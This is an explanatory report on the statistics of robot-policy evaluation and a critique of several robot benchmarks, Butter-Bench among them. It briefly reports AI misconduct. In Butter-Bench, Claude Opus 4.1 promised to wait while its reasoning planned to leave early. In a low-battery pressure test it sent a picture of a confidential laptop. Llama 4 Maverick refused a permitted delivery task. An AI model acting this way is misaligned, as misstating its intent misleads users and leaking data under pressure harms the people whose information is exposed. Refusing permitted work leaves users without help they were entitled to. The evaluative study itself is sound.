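The video also shows only one setting. Holson pointed out that the same policy might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock. After commenters complained that robots were waving a sponge around without really cleaning, he tightened one criterion in his second set of challenges, so a robot must now leave no ketchup residue on the counter. A single video still wins the medal. Another new task includes sliding a fried egg onto a plate unbroken. Holson says he can do this himself only two times out of three, so a single failure would not prove much either.

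### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 2 of 5 runs. The observed rate is 40%, but a robot with a true rate of 20% would produce exactly that result about one time in five, and a robot with a true rate of 70% about one time in eight. A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that is compatible with the observed runs at a stated confidence level. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates because it behaves sensibly even with few runs:

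- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 successes in 5 runs, the centre is about 44% and the half-width about 33 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 77%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
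| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 12 of 30 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% | 87% to 100% |

Going from 5 runs to 30 only halves the width of the confidence interval around a model's success rate. With five runs per task, as in Butter-Bench, an evaluator can tell a model that nearly always fails from one that nearly always succeeds, but can't say much about the models in between.

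The last two rows of the table matter because robot studies often report rates of 0% or 100%, where the commonly used standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading because it is always zero. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of robots in everyday places, reports a success rate of "100.0 ± 0.0" for one policy that opened a drawer in 25 of 25 runs. A policy that fails one time in eight could still succeed in all 25. The study also reports 0.0 ± 0.0 for a task that the evaluators stopped after a single run because it was unsafe. They scored the 24 runs that never took place as failures.

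### Runs needed to tell two systems apart

Showing that one system is better than another takes more runs than estimating the success rate of one. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator wants 80% power to tell a true success rate of 40% from one of 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs for each system is about

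n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

which rounds up to 95. At 15 minutes a run, two systems need about 48 hours of robot time, before resets. The gap between the two rates enters the formula as a square, so halving it roughly quadruples the work. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 runs per system, or more than 190 hours for the pair.

Robot studies rarely make that many runs on one task. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and *RoboDojo* (2026) report 10 runs per task for each policy, Nguyen and colleagues report 25, and *AutoEval* reports 50. If two policies have success rates of 40% and 60% on a task, the chance of detecting the difference on that task is roughly 15% with 10 runs per policy, 30% with 25 and 53% with 50.

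Researchers can get more runs per policy by pooling tasks. Yakefu and colleagues put ten robots of four types online, and teams elsewhere send them movement commands from their own computers. The first benchmark on this system has 30 tasks, such as stacking bowls and watering a plant, and each policy attempts every task ten times, for a total of 300 runs. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. The strongest, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in about 43% of its runs, and its predecessor π0 in 28%. The ranking can change on single tasks. Microsoft's CogACT succeeded in only 12% of its runs overall, but it came first at clearing a desk into a box, with 6 successes in 10 runs, one more than either π model.

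A long leaderboard also contains many comparisons, which makes chance differences more likely. *RoboDojo* tests 10 policies on 18 tasks, with 180 runs per policy. Ten policies make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, two or three pairs would look different by chance. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues do when comparing policies after training them for specific tasks.

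### Why a thousand actions can count as one run

These calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning that if you know the system's overall success rate, the result of one run doesn't help you predict the next. Runs on one robot in one afternoon often violate this assumption because they share the lighting, the operator's way of placing objects, the wear on the gripper and perhaps a weakening battery. A camera that has slipped would also worsen performance in all of them.

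A standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs in each group, such as a session, and r measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 100 runs in 10 sessions of 10. With r at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 100 runs carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

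Runs of the same task also tend to have similar results. On the benchmark of Yakefu and colleagues, π0.5 failed all 10 runs on seven tasks and succeeded in all 10 on three. Treating its 300 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way for its success rate on these 30 tasks. For its success rate on tabletop tasks in general, the 30 tasks are a sample, and the spread between them implies a margin of about 13 points. For that purpose, the 300 runs give less precision than 60 independent ones would. Adding new tasks would narrow this margin, but running each task 100 times instead of 10 would hardly change it.

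How a policy is trained can also limit what its runs show. *RoboDojo* trains each policy once for each type of robot, from a single random starting point. All of a policy's runs on that type of robot therefore test one trained copy, and a second copy trained by the same method might do better or worse. The leaderboard measures the trained copies well enough, but it is a less reliable measure of the methods used to train them.

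A long run counts as one run, however many decisions the agent makes during it. The agent in the invented grow chamber makes 2,880 decisions in 60 days, but they all concern one plant. If the plant started out weak, that affects every decision, and if the agent misjudges the soil in the first week, that affects every later one. A confidence interval that treats the decisions as 2,880 separate observations would therefore be far too narrow. The decisions still help explain the result, for example by showing when the agent noticed a fault.

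At six runs a year, one chamber would take nearly 32 years to complete 95 runs for each of two agents. A graded score, such as the weight of the harvest, can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose one agent harvests 100 grams more than the other on average, and each agent's harvests have a standard deviation of 80 grams. About a dozen runs per agent would then give 80% power. The humanoid robot results in *RoboColosseum* also illustrate the advantage of graded scores. Five policies each attempted five tasks 25 times, and all 625 runs failed. Their success rates were therefore identical, but their average progress through the steps ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

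### Order, blinding and pairing

More runs do not help if the tester favours one system, even unintentionally. Yakefu and colleagues report seeing a measured success rate change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same task, objects and model. To find out how much of this variation came from the testers, they had three groups run the same policies on two tasks. The first group had collected the training data and knew how the objects were usually placed, the second had only just read the instructions, and the third were the models' developers, who were trying to get good results.

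The developers got higher success rates because they gradually settled on object positions where the policy worked, even though the changes they made between runs looked random. Yakefu and colleagues call this the "sweet-spot effect" and illustrate it with a map of one tester's box positions. The newcomers' results were the least stable, because they didn't know how much to vary the positions and could choose good or bad ones by accident.

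The remedy was to have testers match each scene to a stored image laid over the live camera picture, instead of choosing the setup themselves. In the researchers' experience, this gives steadier results than even the experienced testers did. However, every policy faces the same stored scenes, so developers could tune a policy to them. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they have not seen it happen.

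They also distinguish stability, where a model gets the same score each time, from fairness, where models rank in the same order each time. Perfect stability would guarantee fairness, but fairness is easier to achieve. A room that is too dark all day may lower every model's score without changing their order. To make tests fair, they propose that the tester set up the scene first, and that the software then pick a model at random without revealing which one. The tester may still place an object badly, but can't single out a particular model when doing so. The system did not yet offer such tests when they wrote their report.

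Random order also protects against equipment drift, such as the overheating motors that lowered scores in the long *AutoEval* test, by spreading its effect over all the policies. Every score may still be too low.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, both on real robots and in simulation. The work, done at the Toyota Research Institute, used randomisation and blinding. Its co-authors include Hashimoto and Kress-Gazit, who had earlier recommended alternating policies and hiding from the scorer which policy was running.

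Pairing goes further by giving both systems the same scene or task and comparing their results there. Take the 40% and 60% systems again, and suppose that 100 matched scenes turn out like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 36 | 4 |
| A fails | 24 | 36 |

In 72 of the 100 scenes, both systems succeed or both fail, mostly because the scene was easy or hard. In the other 28, only one system succeeds, and in 24 of those it is B. When outcomes agree this often, about 48 pairs give the same statistical power as 95 unpaired runs per system. If the scenes made no difference to the outcome, pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

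The published results for π0.5 and π0 also show the benefit of comparing policies task by task. π0.5 leads by about 15 percentage points on average on the 30 tasks both policies did. A task-by-task comparison puts the true lead between about 7 and 24 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would widen the range to about −1 to 32 points, which would not rule out a tie. The task-by-task range is narrower because π0.5 did better on 16 tasks, worse on 2 and equally well on 12.

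### Stopping early

If evaluators check results as they come in and stop once one system is clearly ahead, an ordinary significance test produces too many false findings. When two systems are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference at ten evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

A sequential test has a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks of the results. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a robot's true success rate is 40% or 60%, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. The evaluator stops when the odds pass 19 to 1 in either direction. Since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26, this happens when the numbers of successes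 and failures differ by eight.

If the true rate is 60%, this takes 37 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 75 to be equally accurate. A robot with a true rate of exactly 50% takes longest, at 64 runs on average, and an unlucky test can take much longer. An evaluator who has the robot for only one day therefore also needs to set a maximum number of runs and be able to report an inconclusive result.

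This rule requires two candidate success rates in advance, which someone comparing two new policies doesn't have. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) addresses that problem. It compares several sequential methods, on real robots and in simulation, with an ideal ratio test that no evaluator could run in practice. A method counts as near-optimal if it stops within 10 runs, or 25%, of the ideal. Some comparisons test two policies, and others test one policy under changed conditions, such as more distracting objects in the scene. Even with early stopping, close comparisons still require many runs, in one case about ten times as many as roboticists usually make.

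### Automating the repetitions

Besides using a sequential test to reduce the number of runs, evaluators can use automation to reduce the human work in each run. *AutoEval* uses an automatic grader and a reset policy. It was a response to evaluations like the one for the robot policy OpenVLA, which took more than 2,500 runs and 100 hours of human labour. Preparing the system for a new task takes under five hours. Someone steers the robot for about ten minutes to collect roughly 1,000 pictures of success and failure, then demonstrates about 100 resets, and the rest is training time.

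To check the automatic results, the researchers tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 runs for each combination, and repeated the tests with human operators. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. To measure ranking errors, the researchers compared each policy with those the automatic test had wrongly ranked above or below it, and recorded the largest true gap in success rate. These gaps averaged 1.5 percentage points, so policies ranked in the wrong order usually had similar success rates.

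The system runs slightly slower than a human evaluator, but the evaluator doesn't have to stay. The researchers estimate that a day of operation, with some time lost waiting for help, gives about 19 hours of testing and takes 3 minutes of human work. A person would need about 16 hours to do the same runs by hand. At 850 runs a day, the 190 runs needed to tell 40% from 60% would take less than six hours.

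But in all 850 of those runs, the robot opens or closes the same drawer, under a lamp that keeps the light constant. The runs measure precisely how well a policy handles that drawer. *AutoEval* cannot vary the camera angle, the lighting or the surrounding objects in a controlled way, and its developers say adding this could require major engineering.

### One standard bench or many different rooms

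Testing on a standard robot at a standard table makes scores comparable, but the results may not apply elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) dropped most of this standardisation. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a central server picked two of seven policies at random. The evaluator, who didn't know which policies they were, arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran each policy in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice.

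This produced 612 comparisons in which the conditions matched within each pair but differed widely between pairs. A common way to turn such results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every policy an ability number:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability is 50% when abilities a and b are equal, and 73% when a is one unit higher. The model does not account for the task, although a very easy or very hard task can hide the difference between two policies. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended it to estimate how difficult different kinds of task are and which policies do unusually well on each kind.

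To test the ranking from the 612 blind pairs, the researchers compared it with a more complete one. After each blind comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. The researchers then ranked the policies by average progress. The ranking from the blind pairs agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 runs per policy. About 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking.

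The comparison somewhat favours *RoboArena*, because the reference ranking comes from the same evaluators, rooms and tasks as the blind pairs and includes the progress scores from those pairs. The result shows that a small random sample of pairs can stand in for a full test on the same varied tasks. It is weaker evidence that the conventional ranking was wrong, because the conventional test used different tasks.

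Because evaluators are free to change the task, lighting, camera and objects all at once, the results can't show which of these made a policy fail. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests to find the cause. Their evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Recording these preferences gives more information from each pair, but it also makes the ranking depend partly on the evaluators' taste.

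*RoboColosseum* applies the method on a larger scale and also compares the two approaches. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, arguing that projects that depend on students and volunteers are hard to sustain. The study covers five VLAs and three general-purpose models acting as agents: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. Claude and GPT-6 Astra led the VLAs by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of progress, while Grok trailed them by 7.5.

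No system's success rate exceeded 13% in any category of task, from picking up objects to using tools. Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and success fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. The ranking uses these ratings as its first estimates of difficulty, then revises the estimates according to which policies succeeded. A task is probably hard if both policies fail and probably easy if both succeed.

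The researchers then checked how much the ranking depended on the choice of sites. They repeatedly split the sites in half, ranked the systems in each half, and counted how many pairs of systems came out in the same order. About 85% of pairs did on a research-grade arm and on a two-armed robot, but only 59% did on a cheap arm called the SO-101. Chance alone would give 50%. For the SO-101, a different set of sites could have produced a substantially different leaderboard.

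Rankings based on random subsets of the data needed about 1,123 comparisons to put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data did, and about 4,755 to reach 95%. However, each subset comes from the data it has to match. The larger one contains 83% of all the comparisons, so it was bound to agree closely, and a fresh set of 4,755 might agree less well. Low success rates are probably part of the reason the ranking needs so much data. If two systems each succeed 10% of the time, independently, both fail in 81% of comparisons, and exactly one succeeds in only 18%.

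Choosing the pairs carefully saves much of this work. After some initial comparisons, the software favours pairs for which one more result would reduce the uncertainty most. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so the fifth comparison of a pair reduces it about 100 times as much as the 101st. This method reached about 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took roughly 1,000.

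The study also ran a standardised test. Each VLA trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a task, then attempted that task 25 times where the researchers had recorded the demonstrations. Each type of robot had five tasks. On the research-grade arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the open-ended test but first in the standardised one, where it succeeded in 84% of runs. Only three of the ten pairs of VLAs on that arm kept the same order in both tests. Four pairs did so on the cheap arm, and six did on the two-armed robot.

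Five policies are too few to show much, since two random orderings of five would often disagree this much. The two tests also used different versions of the policies, different tasks and different ranking methods, so the reversal doesn't come from the change of setting alone. The standardised result is more relevant to a factory that will train a robot for one job at one bench. Someone who wants a robot to handle unfamiliar chores in unfamiliar rooms would learn more from the open-ended result, in which the same policy came last.

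## A controlled benchmark of language models driving an office robot

*RoboColosseum* made its comparisons at 124 sites. Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, instead used one robot in one office and gave every model the same starting position, lighting and obstacles. Its 180 runs are too few to rank the models reliably, but Sharrock and colleagues also read the models' reasoning, which explains much that the scores don't show.

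### Why the robot has no arm

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind build robots that use two models. A language model, called the orchestrator, plans the work and interacts with people. A vision-language-action model (VLA), called the executor, turns each step of the plan into joint angles and gripper positions. When a robot like this fails to bring a cup, either model may have caused the failure. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the orchestrator alone, so they chose a robot simple enough to need no executor.

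Sharrock and colleagues argue that executors are currently the bottleneck. Folding clothes or unloading a dishwasher takes skilled movement but little planning, so Figure can use an orchestrator with 7 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading language models and responds faster. As executors improve and robots take on longer jobs, the choice of orchestrator should matter more. They therefore tested large general-purpose models to find the upper limit of what an orchestrator could currently do.

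The robot is a TurtleBot 4, which looks much like a robot vacuum cleaner. It has a stereo camera, a laser scanner that measures distances, and proximity sensors. Its standard software builds a map, tracks the robot's position on it, avoids obstacles and plans paths. The language model receives the latest observations, reasons about them and picks one tool at a time. The tools let it drive the robot a set distance, rotate it by a set angle, wait, dock, check the battery, take a photograph, view the map with a grid over it, or send the robot to a point on that grid. The model can also read and send messages on Slack, an office chat service. While the robot moves, the harness sends the model a new picture every second.

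### The six tasks

The system prompt describes the model as a robot office manager that has no arms but can carry whatever people put on its tray. It also says that the office is busy, so the model should ask questions only if a task requires them.

| Task | Instruction, in brief | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the boxes left near the exit | Reach the exit and stop close to the boxes |
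| Infer | Say which package has butter in it | Name the brown paper bag, which is marked as needing to stay cold |
| Absence | Bring the butter to the user | Notice that the user is not at the desk, then ask or keep looking |
| Wait | Deliver the butter and go back to charge | Wait for the pickup, or say that it will wait for confirmation |
| Plan | Bring the butter to the kitchen | Reach the kitchen in legs of at most 4 metres |
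| Full delivery | Pass the butter | Collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it to the desk, ask for confirmation both times and dock again, all within 15 minutes |

Each model attempted each task five times. A run passed only if it met every condition within the time limit, with no credit for partial progress.

### The scores

| | Full delivery | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Average | Runs passed |
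|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 12 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 37% | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 9 of 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2 of 30 |
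| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 95% | |

First and second place are one run apart. The 95% confidence interval is 25% to 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% to 41% for Grok 4, which placed fifth, so the order of the top five models is uncertain. Llama 4 Maverick did clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between it and Grok 4 could be due to chance.

The models' ranking also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Three models passed the Search task every time. Without that task, Claude, GPT-5 and Grok 4 would tie with 6 passes each in 25 runs.

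The ranking can't support Sharrock and colleagues' conclusion that training a model to reason about physical space does not improve its practical intelligence. They base this on Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for such reasoning and which scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the difference, 8 passes against 12, is well within chance. As they note, Google has also not said whether it built Gemini ER on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini ER responds about as fast as Flash. If it was built on Flash, the training may have helped a weaker model come close to a stronger one.

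The gap between models and people is much better supported. Three people controlled the robot from a web page that gave them the same tools as the models, and they didn't know the tasks or the office layout beforehand. Their scores are consistent with one attempt per person at each task, which would mean they passed 17 of 18 attempts. Even with so few attempts, their lead of 55 percentage points over the best model is too large to attribute to luck.

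Three people are too few to give a precise human score on any single task, though. The 67% on Wait presumably means one of the three failed, but the paper's limitations section gives 50%. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs and co-author of the paper, presented the results on the forum Hacker News in *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter* (lukaspetersson, 2025). Readers asked how a person could fail to deliver butter, and Petersson only joked that the person had failed "on behalf of the human race". One reader guessed that the person hadn't understood what the test expected, since the instruction never mentions waiting.

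All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Andon Labs' founders discussed the benchmark in a 2026 interview with Latent Space but gave no new scores, so the October 2025 table still appears to be the latest. Newer models do better on other robots. Anthropic reports a rise from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview on its own set of tasks, but this is little evidence of whether newer models would notice an empty chair.

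### How the runs failed

No model passed Absence in any of the 30 runs. The map marks where the user normally sits, but the user has moved. The robot has to notice through its camera that nobody is there and respond. Either asking in a message or driving on to look elsewhere would have been enough. The instruction to ask questions only when necessary may have made the models slightly less likely to ask, but a question was necessary here, and all three people passed.

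In the Wait task, the robot has to stay until the user has taken the butter. The models passed 3 of 30 runs. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have answered.

In one of those passes, Claude Opus 4.1 told the user that it would return to the dock once he had taken the butter, and then called the wait tool. In its reasoning, however, it planned to wait "a brief moment" and then head to the dock. The run passed because a statement that the robot will wait is enough to meet the condition, which makes this pass less convincing. A stricter condition would require the butter to be off the tray before the robot leaves.

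Infer tests steering as well as judgement about packages. GPT-5 took a photograph, drove forward 20 centimetres and named the right bag. In the run where Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag but lost its bearings, it turned the robot 45 degrees right, decided it had overshot, and turned 90 degrees left twice, leaving the robot facing 135 degrees away from its starting direction. Sharrock and colleagues scored this as a failure but note that gathering more information when unsure is usually a good habit, and that people often prefer no answer to a confident wrong one.

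A model can pass runs of the Infer task by guessing. GPT-5 described three packages, and a model that named one of three at random would pass at least two of five runs slightly more than half the time. Llama 4 Maverick passed two runs of Infer and nothing else, so its entire score could come from guessing. Grok 4 passed four runs, which a guesser would do less than one time in 20.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score on Plan, 60%, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck. A sensible route to the kitchen goes round a corner in several short legs, but the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls in between. Once the robot had drifted to within 4 metres of the kitchen, a single command could finish the trip. If Plan is left out for every model, Claude falls from second place to third, with 8 passes in 25 runs against 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and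 9 for GPT-5.

This weakness fits an earlier result from the same company. In Blueprint-Bench, models have to draw an apartment's floor plan from 20 photographs of its interior. Petersson told Latent Space that no model had done statistically better than chance.

Sharrock and colleagues sorted the failures into five kinds, concerning tools, spatial reasoning, social understanding, images and small movements. They labelled each model with its typical faults and concluded that no single weakness held all the models back. The labels are hard to reconcile with the scores. The researchers faulted only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and Grok 4 for social understanding, although every model failed every run of Absence. They faulted GPT-5 for images, although it came second on Infer, the task that depends most on reading a picture. The labels are best read as impressions of how each model tended to go wrong.

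Some failures had little to do with robots. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although according to the prompt, people would load the tray. The benchmark takes its name and main instruction from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a small robot asks its purpose and is told that it passes butter. When told to pass the butter, Gemini 2.5 Pro once recited the robot's lines and offered to help with something else.

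### What splitting the task did to the score

The 4-metre limit had kept models from reaching the later stages of the original long delivery. Sharrock and colleagues made those stages measurable by adding the five shorter tasks and removing the limit from the full delivery. In Infer the robot starts beside the packages, and in Absence and Wait it starts with the butter, so a bad turn early in the delivery no longer prevents the benchmark from measuring how a model treats an absent user.

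It also changed what the overall score means. For the original task, a score of 40% would have meant that the butter arrived in four deliveries out of ten. In the final version, 40% is an equally weighted average over six tasks, and a model can earn most of it without delivering any butter. Gemini ER ranks above Grok 4, with 27% against 23%, but Gemini ER never completed the full delivery and Grok 4 completed it twice. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that Grok 4 is the better choice for delivering butter.

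The paper says that the full delivery combines the five short tasks, but the full delivery's conditions for success don't include picking the right bag or finding someone who has moved. Four models that always failed Absence were therefore still able to pass the full delivery twice each.

Both Wait and the full delivery require waiting, but the models did better on the full delivery, the longer task, with 8 passes in 30 runs compared with 3 on Wait. The difference could be due to chance, though the wording of the Wait instruction may also have contributed. It tells the robot to deliver the butter and head back to charge, so a model that does this immediately has followed it literally. By contrast, three of Gemini ER's five failures on the full delivery came from asking too many questions, which the prompt had told it not to do.

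### Stairs and a low battery

Some of the safety observations were accidental. The models began to avoid the stairs once the prompt mentioned that the robot had wheels, but Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such constraint for a more complicated machine. They think models will have to learn the limits of the bodies they control.

They also tested the models under pressure by running the battery low, leading the model to believe the charger was broken, and offering to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop left open on a desk. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop, possibly without understanding that the document on it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen, but when the user offered to come and close the laptop, it told him where the laptop was.

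The paper does not report giving the same models the same request with a full battery, so the low battery's effect is hard to judge. GPT-5's answer is also ambiguous. Telling a colleague where an unlocked laptop is could be a leak or a sensible way to get it closed, depending on who is asking.

The idea for this test came from early development, when the charging dock malfunctioned while the harness kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to dock. The model produced pages of melodramatic text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. Petersson told Latent Space that he is less interested in problems that fade with newer models than in those that grow.

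### Does it measure practical intelligence?

Sharrock and colleagues take the term "practical intelligence" from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who distinguishes it from the analytical intelligence people use to solve logical problems. Whether Butter-Bench measures practical intelligence is a question of construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure).

Absence and Wait best support the claim. Neither instruction mentions the difficulty, and most people would do the right thing without being told. Petersson said in the interview that earlier robot benchmarks had tested only whether a model could find its way around a space. A robot that reached the right desk but left before anyone had loaded a cup onto the robot would pass such a test without having done anything useful.

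Most objections on Hacker News were about whether a language model should do this job at all. DubiousPusher had found language models very good at turning a request into a list of commands, but thought a classical planning program would coordinate a complex task much better. Others agreed, and one said that using a language model to control a robot's motors was like pounding in a screw.

The comparison with the screw doesn't apply to Butter-Bench, which was designed to leave out motor control. Petersson's co-founder Axel Backlund told Latent Space that a VLA or something similar will probably issue the low-level commands while the language model makes the high-level decisions, as it already does at some robotics companies. A language model can also plan for a robot that has no VLA. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that in a humanoid that cleared up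 an unfamiliar kitchen, GPT-6 Astra decides what to do and calls on five skills, such as grasping, while a laptop calculates how the arm moves.

The point about planning programs is stronger. Ordinary route-planning software can find a path round a corner and split it into 4-metre legs, and the robot came with such software. A short script that sends a message, waits for a reply and then docks would pass Wait every time. Simple programs would beat every model in the table on these two tasks, but Sharrock and colleagues did not run any for comparison. A script can't infer that it should wait, or handle a request that nobody has foreseen. Another Hacker News reader defended the benchmark on roughly those grounds, arguing that people claim language models can plan and have a model of the real world, and that a simple fixed task is a good way to check.

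The benchmark also doesn't isolate high-level decisions as well as its design suggests. In Infer, Claude chose the right bag but lost track of it through two bad turns. On a robot with an executor, the model might have asked for a closer look at the bag and left the turning to the executor. Some failures therefore reflect weakness in a skill that orchestrators may never need, so a low score on Infer doesn't establish a lack of common sense.

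Petersson said they hadn't used a simulation because it would have been too clean. That is a good reason to use a real office, but one office has only some of the mess that robots would meet elsewhere. Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single robot on delivery tasks in a single controlled environment. If practical intelligence is a general ability, models that do well in this office should also do well in other buildings and on errands that don't involve butter. Testing that would take a second site, new tasks and far more than five runs of each task.

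## Experiments that change the controls and keep the model

The bad turns in the butter test suggest that a model's score can depend on how it has to steer. In *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues measured this effect by giving each of twelve models from five companies several sets of controls. Nearly all of their numbers come from simulated machines, because they used a real robot only for a few informal runs.

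### Four sets of controls

The simplest machines were a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot and a pinball game, which the researchers invented so that it could not be in any model's training data. The others were a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen. The robot dog shows how the four sets of controls differ.

| Controls | What the model supplies | Result with the simulated robot dog |
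|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor commands at every step | Opus 4.6 kept the robot balanced but could not make it stand up |
| Written controller | A Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | The best programs kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | A reward function, a network design and a training schedule | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies |
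| Steering a pretrained policy | Walking and turning speeds | Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |

The models ranked differently under different controls. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote balancing programs about as good as those of the best Claude models, but did far worse than those models when commanding the motors directly. GPT-5.4 was also the only model that consistently trained a competent pinball policy, although it had done relatively poorly with the other controls. Every model failed with the humanoid, and none ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position.

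The composite scores range from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Each is an average of normalised results over all the machines and tasks except navigation, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview succeeded in 39% of its runs. A different mix of controls would have given the same models different composite scores. Newer models improved on their predecessors most consistently with the higher-level controls. Under direct control, only some of them improved.

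The number of attempts also affected the results. On the pendulum and the pinball game, most newer models started about as badly as older ones but learned more from their failures. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed much of the progress between generations.

For the arm, direct control meant that the model sent seven numbers at a time to move the gripper, then looked at new pictures and force readings. Each model made 200 runs, five on each of 40 chores such as putting a plate on the stove, and success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successful runs and a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. It touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and corrections. Ranking the two models by touches and grasps would have reversed their order.

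### Stopping the clock

Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to give each command. A real robot would miss 200 to 400 corrections in that time. An object dropped from 30 centimetres hits the floor in a quarter of a second, long before the reply would arrive. With reasoning set to high, a typical reply from Opus 4.6 or 4.7 took 15 to 60 seconds.

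The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. Direct balancing takes 83 commands a second, so two seconds of it requires about 166 commands and 7 to 14 minutes of waiting for the model.

A score obtained this way measures how well a model chooses commands when the world is paused while it decides. Berman and colleagues treat the score as an approximate upper bound and expect models to get faster. The score doesn't show that any of these models could balance a real robot today by commanding its motors. It also doesn't predict how a particular faster model would do, because developers often speed up a model by shrinking it or shortening its reasoning, and either change could affect its choices.

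Pausing also helps direct control more than it helps a written program. Once the model has written the program, the program runs by itself and can issue commands as fast as the robot needs them. Direct balancing cannot work at all without the pause, so the gap between the two would be much wider in real time than it is in the paused scores.

Slow replies are less of a problem for an arm fixed to a table, which can stay still while it waits for the next command. According to the appendix, the arm simulation kept running between commands, but the main text refers to a "paused simulator upper bound" for the arm as well. Pausing probably makes little difference in chores where objects rarely move unless the arm moves them.

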